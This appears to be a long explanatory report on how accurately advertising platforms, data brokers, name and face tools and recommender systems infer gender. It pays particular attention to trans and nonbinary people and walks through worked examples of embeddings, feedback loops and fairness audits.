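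An error rate of about 10% makes sense for a program that sees only a current name, because a name table gives the right label to a trans woman who publishes as Emma. Academic bylines are probably more up to date than most customer files, such as the loyalty card record that still had Kit's old name and led to the wrong label. The result may therefore understate how often name lookups are wrong when data brokers run them on old commercial lists.

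Better software cannot remove all of these errors. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of the name Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies in a reference table are women, a program that labels every Leslie a woman is wrong for the other 23%, and no program that looks only at the name can do better.

The program can, however, leave a name unlabeled. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of Gender API, NamSor and genderize.io, tested labeling only names above a confidence threshold. Fewer of the labels were wrong, but many more people had no label, and the overall error rate went up, particularly for people from Asian countries. That error rate counts a missing label as an error, which is reasonable for a researcher counting women in medicine, but someone like Kit might prefer to have no label.

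### Writing, profiles and faces

Programs that guess gender from text have done much worse than name tables, at least in public tests. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2023) tested three online tools, uClassify, Readable and Hacker Factor's Gender Guesser, on 660,000 Reddit comments and about two million Tumblr posts. The tools were right about half the time for male and female writers, although the makers of Readable and Gender Guesser claimed 70% accuracy.

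All three tools labeled most of the nonbinary writers' Tumblr posts "female", and uClassify and Readable did the same with their Reddit comments. Jaiswal and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the stereotype that nonbinary people are effeminate. The results for men suggest a simpler explanation, at least for uClassify: it labels most text female, whoever wrote it. It was right about only 13% of men's Reddit comments, and since its only labels are male and female, it must have labeled the other 87% female.

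Jaiswal and colleagues then trained their own classifier, using the language model BERT, with "nonbinary" as a third label. In the test they considered most realistic, it correctly labelled 77% of all comments and 90% of those by nonbinary writers. The 90% is probably too high, because for most of the Reddit data the "true" gender came from the forum where the comment appeared, and the nonbinary comments came from forums about being nonbinary. Their example of a comment that BERT labelled correctly is a discussion of pronouns and identity labels. A program can score well on such data by recognising the subject, and might still label a nonbinary person male when they write about football.

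Researchers have difficulty establishing a true gender to check guesses against. For the 2024 paper *Categorizing the non-categorical*, Sarah Shugars and colleagues matched X users to US voter records and determined each person's gender from the sex in the voter file, the pronouns or gendered words in their profile, and the judgement of someone who looked at the account. According to a summary from the Rutgers School of Communication and Information, where Shugars works, *Research Misidentifying Gender in Online Content May Result in Exacerbating Gendered Disparities*, the pronouns people listed often agreed with their voter registration but agreed less well with an outsider's judgement.

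Which group got more attention depended on how gender was labeled. Men's posts got more attention than women's when gender came from the voter file, but people who used she/her got more than people who used he/him when it came from pronouns. People who used they/them or mixed pronouns got less attention than either group. The voter file has no category for them, so a researcher using it alone could not have identified them.

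Lockhart and colleagues note that most earlier evaluations of tools that infer gender from names treated a human guess as the truth. These evaluations therefore have the same weakness as the Twitter datasets that annotators labelled from profile pictures.

Facial classifiers have the same pattern of errors, though the best-known test dates from 2019. Scheuerman and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on photos with hashtags such as #woman and #transman. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) reproduces their results. On average, the services were right for 98% of women and 98% of men, but for only 87% of trans women and 71% of trans men. None could return a nonbinary label.

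### Data brokers and Google

In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) found that some data brokers do worse than a coin flip at identifying men. They linked a platform that connects advertisers to many brokers with Pureprofile, a survey panel whose members had described themselves, to check whether browsers sold as "male" belonged to men. In the "male" segments of 14 brokers, on average 42.3% of the browsers did. The share ranged from 25.7% to 62.7% and was above 50% for only three brokers.

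Statisticians call this rate precision. If an advertiser buys 1,000 browsers labeled male from a broker with 42.3% precision, about 423 of them belong to men. The rate doesn't measure how many men the broker left out of the segment or how accurate its "female" segment is, so it doesn't show that brokers get 58% of people wrong.

Whether the average broker's 42.3% accuracy in identifying men was worse than chance depends on the share of men among the panel members the brokers could have picked. Neumann and colleagues compared it with 50%, because men and women use the internet about equally. But if six in ten of the available panel members were women, random picks would have been right 40% of the time, and the average broker would have done slightly better than chance.

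Some of the errors come from shared devices. When a mother, a father and a teenager use the same tablet, a broker has to give the browser one gender. Average accuracy was 51.4% for households without children and 37.2% for households with children. These errors are unrelated to anyone's gender identity, and they probably affect far more people than misgendering in the usual sense does.

Advertisers did better when they also used buying software that chose among data sources and websites. In early 2016, Neumann and colleagues asked six such services to run a charity campaign in Australia for men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the ad views reached that group, which made up about 26.5% of internet users. The share was 72% for the best service and 40% for the worst.

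Browsers and brokers have changed since these tests, and no public test of comparable detail seems to have replaced them in 2025 or 2026. The most recent evidence is the 2024 follow-up by Neumann, Tucker and three colleagues, which covered 15 brokers in five field tests. People with higher incomes and those in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one. Neumann and Tucker attribute this to the size of a person's digital footprint, since people who spend more time online and own more devices leave more evidence. Differences between the brokers, including their methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The price of the data did not predict accuracy either, according to Klein's account of a talk by Tucker, *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*.

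Switching to a more expensive broker is therefore unlikely to fix an advertiser's labels. The findings also suggest that a trans person with a low income may be mislabeled for two separate reasons, because the broker has little data on them and because its old records contradict their gender. Neumann and Tucker measured the first, and nobody has measured the two together. Tucker asked why researchers were still studying the accuracy of age and gender data in 2022, and called those "narrow, binary definitions" outdated.

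Google did much better than the brokers, mainly because it often made no guess. In October 2014, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, for *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018). Participants reported their gender and pasted in a copy of the Google page showing what it had inferred about them. The page had separate entries for gender, one for Google's own services and one for its ads across the web.

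Among the 397 logged-in participants, Google's services showed the right gender for 66%, the wrong one for 5% and none for 29%. Google's web-wide system showed the right gender for 74%, the wrong one for 8% and none for 18%. When Google showed a gender, it was wrong about 7% of the time on its own services and 10% across the web. Among the 84 logged-out participants, Google's services showed no gender for any of them, and the web-wide system showed one for only 22, of which about 18 were right.

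The error rates for logged-in users are low partly because some of them had presumably told Google their gender when they opened an account. Tschantz and colleagues could not tell whether Google used the displayed gender to target ads. Google has since stopped showing the page to people who are logged out, so nobody can repeat that half of the study.

The results list all 481 participants as either female or male. Tschantz and colleagues excluded three others for not reporting their gender and age. Any nonbinary participants either picked one of the two answers or were left out of the data.

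### Which studies recorded trans and nonbinary people

The studies with the most direct evidence about advertising companies other than X recorded no trans or nonbinary people. The studies that did record them mostly tested other software, as the table shows.

| Study | Labels tested | Source of the "true" gender | Trans or nonbinary people recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues | X's own labels | Users' survey answers | About 11 transgender and 48 nonbinary people in the whole sample |
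| Lockhart and colleagues | Name lookups | Scholars' survey answers | 97 transgender people; 139 or 150 nonbinary people (the paper has both numbers) |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Text tools | Profile descriptions and choice of forum | Nonbinary writers, but no separate category for trans writers |
| Scheuerman and colleagues | Face analysis | Hashtags on photos | Both |
| Neumann and colleagues | Brokers' "male" segments | A survey panel | Neither; the results count only whether a person was male |
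| Tschantz and colleagues | Google's displayed labels | Users' survey answers | Neither |

The best estimate for trans and nonbinary people on a real advertising platform comes from one survey of one company, with 86 people in that group. Labels inferred from names, from faces and from X's mixture of signals were all wrong more often for people who were not cisgender. This pattern is more convincing than any one number, although the researchers used different samples and definitions.

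The evidence on trans women and trans men in particular has a large gap. Name lookups were wrong for about one in ten of them, and face analysis for between one in eight and three in ten. The error rate for X's labels could be inside or outside that range.

### How a good average hides a bad error rate

Companies usually quote one overall accuracy figure, which is an average of the figures for each group, weighted by the group's size:

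accuracy = Σ (share of users in the group) × (1 − the group's error rate)

Take the two error rates from X, 6% and 40%, and suppose that the people with the 40% rate make up 1% of users. Then

accuracy = 0.99 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.9306 + 0.0060 = 0.9366

The system labels 93.7% of users correctly. If the error rate were 6% for both groups, it would label 94.0% correctly. An error rate more than six times as high for one group therefore lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

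By the same calculation, cutting the small group's error rate from 40% to 6% would raise overall accuracy by 0.34 points, while cutting the large group's rate from 6% to 5.6% would raise it by about 0.40 points. An engineering team with a target for overall accuracy would sensibly work on the large group first, even if nobody had decided to neglect trans users.

Most people with a wrong label are therefore cisgender. Of every 634 errors in this example, 594 affect cisgender people and 40 affect trans people. A company that checks a random sample of its errors will mostly find causes such as shared tablets and ambiguous names, and may conclude that gender identity has little to do with its errors. That is true of the errors overall, but a trans user still has a 40% chance of being given the wrong label.

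A system that has only the labels male and female has an error rate of 100% for nonbinary users. If 0.5% of users are nonbinary, its overall accuracy cannot exceed 99.5%, even if it labels every man and woman correctly.

Detecting such a gap takes many more people than a general accuracy test does. In a random sample of 1,000 users, a group that makes up 1% of users would contribute about ten people, and with a 40% error rate about four of them would have the wrong label. Four errors in ten people is compatible with a true rate between roughly 17% and 69%. To get even the 86 people in the X survey, an auditor would need a random sample of about 8,600 users or would have to specifically recruit trans and nonbinary participants.

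## How does gender enter a recommender system, even when no one records it?

Like ad delivery, a recommender system can treat men and women differently without storing anyone's gender, because it learns from what they watch, read and listen to. Error rates like those for X or for name lookups do not cover this, because there is no gender label to compare with the person's own answer.

### Scores and embeddings

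Many large recommenders describe each user and each item by an embedding, a list of numbers also called a vector. To estimate how well an item suits a user, the software multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

Here u is the user's vector and v is the item's. The items with the highest scores go to the top of the page.

The software learns these numbers from users' behaviour, usually starting with random ones. It predicts which items each user chose, compares the prediction with the record, and slightly adjusts the user's and item's vectors to improve the next prediction. After many rounds, people who chose similar things have similar vectors, and so do items that the same people chose.

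Nobody decides in advance what a position in the list stands for. It may track something people have a name for, such as how violent a film is, or a mixture of things with no name. Early work on matrix factorisation, a standard way to learn embeddings, gave the example of an axis running from films "geared toward females" to films for males, according to Pinney and colleagues. People supply names like these, but the software can learn the positions from just a record of who watched what.

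### A starting guess for new users

Designers can also include gender deliberately, as an input alongside age or country, and let the software learn how much it helps the predictions. Gender helps most with the cold-start problem, when a new user has no learned vector. One solution, a numerical version of Grundy's stereotypes, is to start new users at the average vector of existing users with the same gender label.

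Suppose a service represents each user's tastes with two numbers. The average is (0.6, 0.2) for users labelled female and (0.2, 0.6) for users labelled male. A new user labelled female starts at (0.6, 0.2), but their true tastes are (0.1, 0.9). The service can show them item A, whose vector is (0.9, 0.1), or item B, whose vector is (0.1, 0.9).

| | Score for item A | Score for item B |
|---|---|---|
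| Starting guess (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24 |
| True tastes (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |

The service puts A first, although B suits this user far better.

If the user is a trans man labelled female, correcting the label would help. Starting from the male average, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.56, which is the right order. But the user could equally be a cisgender woman whose label is correct, and the list would be just as bad. A nonbinary user has no average of their own, though the male or female average might happen to fit.

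Starting everyone at the overall average would avoid these errors. With equal numbers of men and women, that average is (0.4, 0.4) and both items score 0.40, so A gets no advantage. Asking newcomers to pick a few favourites would probably work even better.

### The feedback loop

A bad start can persist because the service learns from responses to its own suggestions. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, describe a cycle in which the system ranks items, users click or rate what they see, and the system adds those responses to its data before ranking again.

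Suppose the service shows the new user only its top item, and each click moves the user's vector a tenth of the way towards that item's vector. Suppose the chance of a click equals the true score, so the user clicks on A about 18% of the time. The first click moves their vector from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.63, 0.19). A now scores 0.59 and B 0.23, so the gap has grown from 0.32 to 0.35, and every further click on A widens it. The service never shows B, so it gets no data showing that the user would click on B 82% of the time.

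Four clicks on B, with none on A in between, would have put B on top. This user would click on B about four of every five times it was shown, so a service that showed B a few times would correct its ranking almost immediately. The harm from the loop therefore depends on how often a service shows items it predicts will do badly.

Counting the times the user ignored A would also help. But people ignore items for many reasons, including not noticing them. Roy and colleagues note that systems usually treat views, clicks and purchases as signs of liking.

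The loop also preserves the guess for the next newcomer. Suppose that of 100 users labelled female, 90 have tastes of (0.6, 0.2) and ten have tastes of (0.1, 0.9). Their true average is (0.55, 0.27). But if the service has stored each of the ten at (0.63, 0.19), because they sometimes clicked on A and never saw B, it calculates an average of about (0.60, 0.20) and counts the ten as evidence for a stereotype they do not fit.

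Roy and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that something similar happens with films. They argue that services promote action films more to men, which can create gendered viewing patterns and narrow what each gender sees.

### How researchers find a gender direction

Even if a service never asks for gender and starts everyone at the same point, the vectors it learns can still correlate with gender. The most detailed public measurement is in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (2023), by Beattie, Lin and colleagues at Spotify. They studied the part of a podcast recommender that picks candidates for the final ranking, training it once with users' gender as an input and once without. They then examined the vectors of 9,500 female and 9,500 male users in the United States and of 31,181 English-language podcasts.

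Attribute association bias occurs when a recommender system's vectors are significantly associated with a trait such as gender. For example, a podcast's vector can lie closer to the vectors of men than to those of women, even though a podcast has no gender.

The simplest of their methods is to average the men's vectors, average the women's, and subtract one from the other. The result is a gender direction. In the example above it is

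(0.2, 0.6) − (0.6, 0.2) = (−0.4, 0.4)

Cosine similarity measures how closely a vector lines up with the gender direction. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Item B scores 0.62 and item A scores −0.62, so B is "male" and A is "female" in this limited sense.

The averages of any two groups will differ at least slightly, so Beattie and colleagues tested each gender direction against random vectors. One direction, built from randomly matched pairs of men and women, failed the test, and they advise against using it. A direction labeled "gender" in software may therefore reflect something else.

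They then compared true crime podcasts, which had mostly female listeners according to the company's own data, with sport podcasts, which had mostly male ones. For each podcast, they subtracted its average cosine similarity to the men's vectors from its average similarity to the women's, then added up the results by genre. Removing gender as an input to the recommender cut the difference between the genres by about a fifth, from 612 to 481. But the effect size, which divides the average difference by the spread of the scores, only fell from 1.81 to 1.78. Removing the input mostly shrank all the scores together, so the two genres stayed about as distinct as before.

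### How well viewing and listening predict gender

Beattie and colleagues tested whether the user vectors carry gender by training a simple classifier to predict it from them. When gender had been an input to the recommender, the classifier was right for 99.3% of test users. Without that input, it was still right for 82% or 83% (the paper gives both figures). Half the users were women, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

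Another version of the test predicted gender from the average vector of the top three podcasts in each person's history, without the user vectors. Accuracy was 83.2% when the recommender had used gender and 82.9% when it had not. Removing gender from the recommender's input mainly changed who was misclassified. The share of women classified as men fell from 17.9% to 11.3%, while the share of men classified as women rose from 15.7% to 23.7%.

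Other researchers have tried this on films and music. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, predicted gender from user vectors, and Roy and colleagues predicted it from film ratings. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) predicts it from the recommendations people receive. The last column of the table gives the score for a program that always guesses the more common gender.

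| Study | Evidence | Score | Score without using the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beattie and colleagues | Podcast user vectors, no gender input | 82–83% | 50% |
| Beattie and colleagues | Top three podcasts, no gender input | 83% | 50% |
| Ganhör and colleagues | Film user vectors | 71% (balanced) | 50% |
| Ganhör and colleagues | Music user vectors | 72% (balanced) | 50% |
| Roy and colleagues | Film ratings, MovieLens | 80% | 72% |
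| Roy and colleagues | Film ratings, Yahoo | 75–76% | 71% |
| *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* | Film recommendations, MovieLens | 76% | 72% |

Each balanced score is the average of the share of women and the share of men the program classified correctly, so a program that always answered "male" would not score well.

The film results are weaker than they look, because 72% of the users in the MovieLens dataset are men, so labelling every user male would be right 72% of the time. Roy and colleagues' programs were right for 80% of users. The published precision of about 0.62 must refer to the users they labelled female, because the other figures rule it out for men. So nearly four in ten of the people labelled female were recorded as men. Predictions from the recommendation lists scored only a little above 72% for films, and 65% and 68% on two other datasets.

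Podcasts may be an unusually easy case because their audiences are strongly gendered, and Beattie and colleagues say that other media might give weaker results. In all these studies, consumption data predicts recorded gender well above chance across a group, but its predictions for any one person are quite unreliable.

Roy and colleagues also measured how many people fit the stereotype. They asked 630 people which film genres they liked. Men were more likely to favour action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror and war, and women to favour romance, drama, family films and animation. The researchers then counted how many films each user had rated in each group of genres. For 25.5% of MovieLens users and 27.5% of Yahoo users, the counts fit the other gender's preferences better. About 1% of adults are trans, so most of these users are presumably cisgender.

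Outsiders can make such predictions too. Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *From Beats to Breaches*, used the public playlists of 739 people to predict 15 traits, including gender, age, smoking and personality. Their method needs only a link to someone's profile and a set of other users whose traits are known. A broker could do the same even if the streaming service had deleted its gender field.

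### Removing gender from the vectors

Several groups have tried to strip the pattern out of the vectors themselves. The best-known method is adversarial training, which an early paper, *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (2019), applied to age, gender and occupation. It trains two programs together. The recommender learns to predict what users will choose, while an adversary tries to guess each user's gender from the vector. The recommender's objective is to minimise

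L_rec − λ · L_adv

where L_rec is its own prediction error, L_adv is the adversary's error and λ sets how much weight to give to hiding gender. The minus sign rewards the recommender when the adversary does badly.

Ganhör and colleagues did this with gradient reversal. Training normally computes how to change the vector so that the adversary guesses better. Gradient reversal flips the sign of that change before it reaches the recommender, so the vector moves in a direction that makes guessing harder.

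To test the result, they froze the finished recommender and trained a new attacker on its vectors. The attacker's balanced accuracy was 0.572 on films and 0.609 on music, compared with 0.707 and 0.717 using the ordinary recommender's vectors. Since chance is 0.5, the method removed about two-thirds of the attacker's advantage over chance on films and half on music.

The recommendations got slightly worse. NDCG, which measures how near the top of the list the right items appear, fell from 0.621 to 0.593 on films and from 0.211 to 0.206 on music. However, an ordinary recommender trained for just as long scored 0.591 and 0.206, so most of the loss seems to come from the long training, and hiding gender may have had very little effect on the recommendations' quality.

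The test also shows why a company should not rely on its own adversary to check whether gender information has been removed. With a high enough λ, the performance of the film recommender's adversary at predicting gender fell almost to chance during training, but new attackers consistently did better because the vectors still contained gender information that the adversary had not found.

*Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) removes traits from a recommender after training, which suits a company that no longer has its training data, and tests the result with an attacker trained on 80% of users. *RAID* (2025) returns to removing traits during training. It also points out that attackers can use the recommendations themselves, which removing traits from the vectors does not necessarily prevent.

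Hayder et al. (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, replaced some recommended items with random ones to hide gender. As they added more random items, gender became harder to infer, but the recommendations got worse. Cecconello and colleagues added decoy playlists to people's profiles, which lowered the prediction scores by about ten points on average. They propose that the streaming service add the decoys and not reveal which playlists are real. Neither method makes gender impossible to infer, and a recommender that reflects people's tastes will probably always reveal something about any trait linked to taste.

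### Does deleting gender end the classification?

A service that deletes its gender field has no label to sell, no wrong value to display and no recorded gender to base a new user's first recommendations on. Beattie and colleagues found that deleting the field reduced the association between gender and podcast genres by a statistically significant amount. They still call it a "superficial" fix if the aim is to remove gender bias entirely.

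A company could go further and delete the gender direction from each vector. If g is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

u′ = u − (u · g) g

For the user whose tastes are (0.1, 0.9), this gives (0.5, 0.5), and items A and B now both score 0.50. The service no longer favors A, but it has also lost the user's preference for B, because the gender direction in this example is the same as the difference in taste between A and B. Real vectors have many more positions and would lose much less, but some loss of this kind is likely wherever tastes correlate with gender.

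Deleting the direction also leaves the two categories in place, because the direction is the difference between the averages of people labelled male and people labelled female. Nonbinary people contribute to it only if they have been labelled male or female. The method still places everyone on the line between the two averages, so it represents a nonbinary listener as somewhat male or somewhat female.

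The method can also miss nonbinary people altogether. In a hypothetical set of vectors with a third position, men average (0.2, 0.6, 0), women average (0.6, 0.2, 0) and nonbinary users average (0.4, 0.4, 0.7). The gender direction is (−0.4, 0.4, 0), and nonbinary users average exactly halfway between men and women along it, so an auditor would call them neutral. Deleting that direction leaves the third position unchanged, so nonbinary users are still easy to pick out. The recommender could then pass a test for gender bias and still group nonbinary users separately.

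Nobody knows whether real recommenders look like this, because the tests use two labels. Ganhör and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their data has only female and male users, and say that their method would work with more categories. But it would first need the new labels, which means asking people for the information that some of them least want a company to have. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) has only two labels because its data preparation drops users with no stated gender and artists whose gender is "other".

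Beattie and colleagues also found a hint that the two categories fit badly even for podcasts. Without gender as an input, their classifier got better at recognising podcasts with mostly female listeners and much worse with mostly male ones. They suggest that the vectors may separate "male" from "not male" instead of male from female, and say that checking this would require non-binary data.

Beattie and colleagues raise the possibility that some gendered patterns are worth keeping because they help people find podcasts they enjoy, but they leave the question open. They see the harm as pushing users towards gendered listening that they might not otherwise choose. By that standard, a trans man who likes true crime has grounds to complain if the service recommends it because it once classified him as a woman, but not if it recommends it because he listens to it. The vectors alone do not show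 which reason applies.

### Recommenders built on large language models

Some newer recommenders ask a large language model to choose items, so gender can enter through ordinary words in the instructions. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, gave three small language models the recent history of a news reader or job seeker and asked for five recommendations. The instructions referred to the person as "this user", "him", "her" or "them". The study used 300 people from each of two datasets.

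The researchers then added instructions to avoid bias. They compared the list for each pronoun with the "this user" list, and measured the pronoun's effect as the gap in similarity between the most and least similar pronouns. For job titles, an explicit instruction not to be biased on gender cut the gap from 0.077 to 0.027 in Meta's Llama, but widened it from 0.061 to 0.180 in Google's Gemma. For news, the same instruction led the models to recommend far more stories about women when the pronoun was "her", while the results for "him" and "them" changed little. Telling a model to ignore gender can apparently increase the influence of gender on its recommendations.

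The study is unusual in including "them", but the result is weak evidence about nonbinary people, because English speakers also use "them" for someone whose gender they do not know. The models may well have treated it that way.

Leaving the user's gender out of the prompt does not ensure equal results either. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) tests film recommenders with and without the user's gender in the prompt, and reports that models tuned for accuracy still gave unequal results by gender.

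The largest of these experiments concerns the people who write posts rather than those who read them. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a YouGov survey. It tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them new by late 2026, by giving each model 100 posts at a time and asking for the best ten.

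The experiment also varied the goal, with six versions such as "popular", "informative" or "controversial", and the information provided, with five levels from the text alone to the text plus likes, follower counts and the author's survey answers. Three models, six goals and five levels make 90 conditions, and the researchers ran each one 100 times.

Given only the text of the posts, Claude and Gemini picked men's posts more often than women's, while GPT-4o Mini mildly favoured women's. Averaged over the three models, men's share of the chosen posts was within one percentage point of their share of the rejected ones when the goal was popularity or engagement, but 11.5 points higher when the goal was controversy. With controversy as the goal, even GPT-4o Mini favoured men's posts.

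Pagan and colleagues attribute much of this to the posts' subject and style. All three models favored longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues, and some groups write more of those than others. Adjusting for these features shrank the typical difference between groups by about a third. A smaller gender difference remained in all three models (Claude's coefficient for male authors fell from 0.10 to 0.04). Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps between groups, while giving the models each author's gender, age and other traits changed little.

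The experiment tested only ranking. The models received no information about readers or their clicks, so the results do not cover personalisation or the feedback loop. The survey also coded every author as female (54.1%) or male (45.9%), so it cannot show whether the models passed over nonbinary people's posts, or whether trans men and trans women fared differently from other men and women.

In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to guess each author's gender from a post. Claude was right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "female". GPT-4o Mini and Gemini declined to guess for most posts. Gemini still favoured men's posts under all six goals, so a model's ranking can depend on a writer's gender even when the model declines to label it.

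## What do fairness studies of recommender systems show about trans and nonbinary people?

Fairness studies show almost nothing about trans and nonbinary people directly, because nearly all of them compare men with women. Researchers need gender labels to check whether a recommender treats groups equally, and they usually take these from an existing dataset that records only two genders. The results then leave nonbinary people out or count them as men or women. Trans women and trans men are usually somewhere in the data, but nothing distinguishes them from other users, so nobody can check whether they get worse recommendations.

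### How researchers use gender

Pinney and colleagues reviewed research on search engines and recommender systems by searching four conferences and one journal for papers from 2017 to 2021 that mentioned sex or gender. They found 801, excluded 203 workshop summaries and coded the other 598. Most of these only mentioned gender, but 73 had a gender variable, and 62 of those sorted people into men and women without acknowledging that anyone might be neither.

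The review's breakdown of the remaining 11 papers adds up to only ten. Six added a label such as "unisex" or "mixed gender", which describes clothes better than people. Four acknowledged that two categories were too few but still used two. None had a category that affirmed nonbinary identities. One person did all the coding, but the counts are probably reliable because it is easy to check whether a paper has two gender categories.

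Among the papers with a gender variable, the number dealing with bias or fairness rose from two in 2017 to eight in 2021. Pinney and colleagues consider fairness audits one of the better reasons to use gender, but they warn that an audit limited to men and women may reinforce discrimination against nonbinary people. They also recommend using methods that can handle more than two groups, even when the data has only two, so that others can update the analysis if better data appears.

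The advice against personalising by gender also applies to new users with no history. A new user who clicks on a stereotyped suggestion might have clicked on any comparable item, but the click still looks like evidence for the stereotype.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count for recommender research after 2021. The nearest newer review, *Beyond the binary* (2024), covers speech technology. It examined 107 papers from a ten-year period and found that 86% treated gender as binary and 74% did not define it. Broader definitions became more common from 2023, but most papers that year still lacked them.

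Recent recommender papers suggest a smaller change, from not discussing the use of two gender categories to acknowledging it in a footnote. A study of dating recommendations, *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness* (2024), has a footnote that attributes its two categories to limited data and says they do not reflect the researchers' opinions. The study groups users by the share of their interactions that involve the "opposite gender", which is undefined for nonbinary users. There are too few papers to establish a trend, but none of the recommender studies from 2024 or later described below gives separate results for nonbinary people.

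### Fairness to users

A music service can treat its female listeners well and female artists badly, or the reverse. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates fairness to the people who receive recommendations from fairness to the people whose work the system recommends.

Studies of users mostly test whether recommendations are equally accurate for each group. Researchers hide part of each person's history, have the recommender predict it, and compare average accuracy across groups. *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2021) did this with data from Last.fm, a site that logs what people listen to. The dataset has two billion listening records from 120,322 users. Fewer than half of the users, 55,771, had a recorded gender, which was always male or female.

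The main experiment used listening histories from 15,557 men and 4,415 women. Melchiorre and colleagues gave six algorithms 80% of each test user's tracks and checked how many of the hidden 20% appeared near the top of the recommendations. Accuracy differed significantly between men and women. The researchers then repeated the women's histories in the training data until there were as many women as men. This narrowed the gaps slightly and reduced accuracy only a little (the best algorithm's NDCG fell from 0.364 to 0.359).

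The study left out roughly 64,500 users with no recorded gender, and acknowledges in a footnote that two categories do not represent everyone. Those users may well include nonbinary listeners who found neither option right, along with many men and women who skipped the question.

Research on film recommendation relies heavily on MovieLens, a set of ratings from a recommendation site. One widely used version records 1,709 of its 6,040 users as women and the rest as men. Researchers still use its gender column. *Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (2025), for example, compares the kinds of film its system recommends to each gender.

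Melchiorre and colleagues summarise two earlier studies. In 2018, Ekstrand and others found that simple algorithms for recommending films and music varied in accuracy with users' age and gender, and that the larger group did not always get the better recommendations. In 2019, Lin and others found that algorithms which rely on similar users or similar films pushed everyone towards the genres that men preferred, while some other algorithms weakened people's genre preferences.

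The gender field in MovieLens has only two values, male and female, so any nonbinary users are counted in the average for men or for women, and their scores affect the measured gap between the two.

### Fairness to artists and authors

Research on creators has looked most closely at music. *Female Artist Representation in Music Streaming* (2020), the Spotify audit, compared recommended streams with the music that 200,000 US users chose, and found a slightly higher share of women in the recommended streams. The audit's categories were male artists, female artists and mixed-gender groups, where "mixed" describes a band's line-up, not a person's gender.

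In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) studied what happens when a music recommender repeatedly learns from listeners' choices among its own suggestions. They used listening data from the Last.fm dataset and artists' genders from MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia. In each round, the recommender suggested artists, simulated listeners chose among them, and the recommender trained on those choices. After five rounds, the researchers compared four ways of re-ranking the lists and four models of how listeners choose, including one in which listeners were 10% more likely to pick men.

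The listeners' behaviour barely affected the balance between men and women, but re-ranking did. The most effective method moved every male artist down seven places. Even moving one female artist to the top of the list worked quite well, because people pay most attention to the top. A common estimate of attention gives the item at rank r a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1), so the first five places get 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. If women hold places four and five in a list of five, they get 28% of the attention with 40% of the places. Moving the first woman to the top raises their share to 47%. *Interview with Christine Bauer at Science Notes* (2026), which covers this research, reports that tracks by women usually appear later in recommendation lists than tracks by men.

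The dataset is unusual because it includes nonbinary artists. Of its 436,789 artists, 950 (0.2%) are in a group that combines MusicBrainz's "nonbinary" and "other" labels. But Ferraro and colleagues report results only for men and women, because they considered this group too small to support conclusions.

The four remedies would affect nonbinary artists in different ways. Moving men down helps nonbinary artists as much as it helps women. Moving the first woman to the top pushes down any nonbinary artist who was ahead of her. A third remedy, FA\*IR, sets a single 50% target for all "non-male" artists, which a list could meet with women alone. A service choosing among the remedies based on the published results would not know how its choice would affect nonbinary artists.

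*Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2019) connects readers' ratings to authors' genders by combining data from Amazon, Goodreads and the reading community BookCrossing with library records. Among books whose author's gender was known, women wrote 22.7% of those in the Library of Congress and 37.7% of those on Goodreads, where their books received 48.2% of readers' ratings and other interactions. In a sample of 1,000 Goodreads users, books by women made up about 45% of a person's history on average. Four algorithms trained on the full Goodreads interaction data gave those users lists in which between 42% and 49% of the books were by women.

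Ekstrand and Kluver also adjusted each list to contain about as many books by women as by men. The more careful of their two methods reduced the algorithms' accuracy by between 2% and 7% on the same Goodreads data. It skips a book if adding it would make the imbalance worse, but never skips one whose author has no recorded gender, since that book cannot change the count. A nonbinary author without a gender label is therefore neither helped nor penalized, while one whom the library has recorded as male competes for the men's places.

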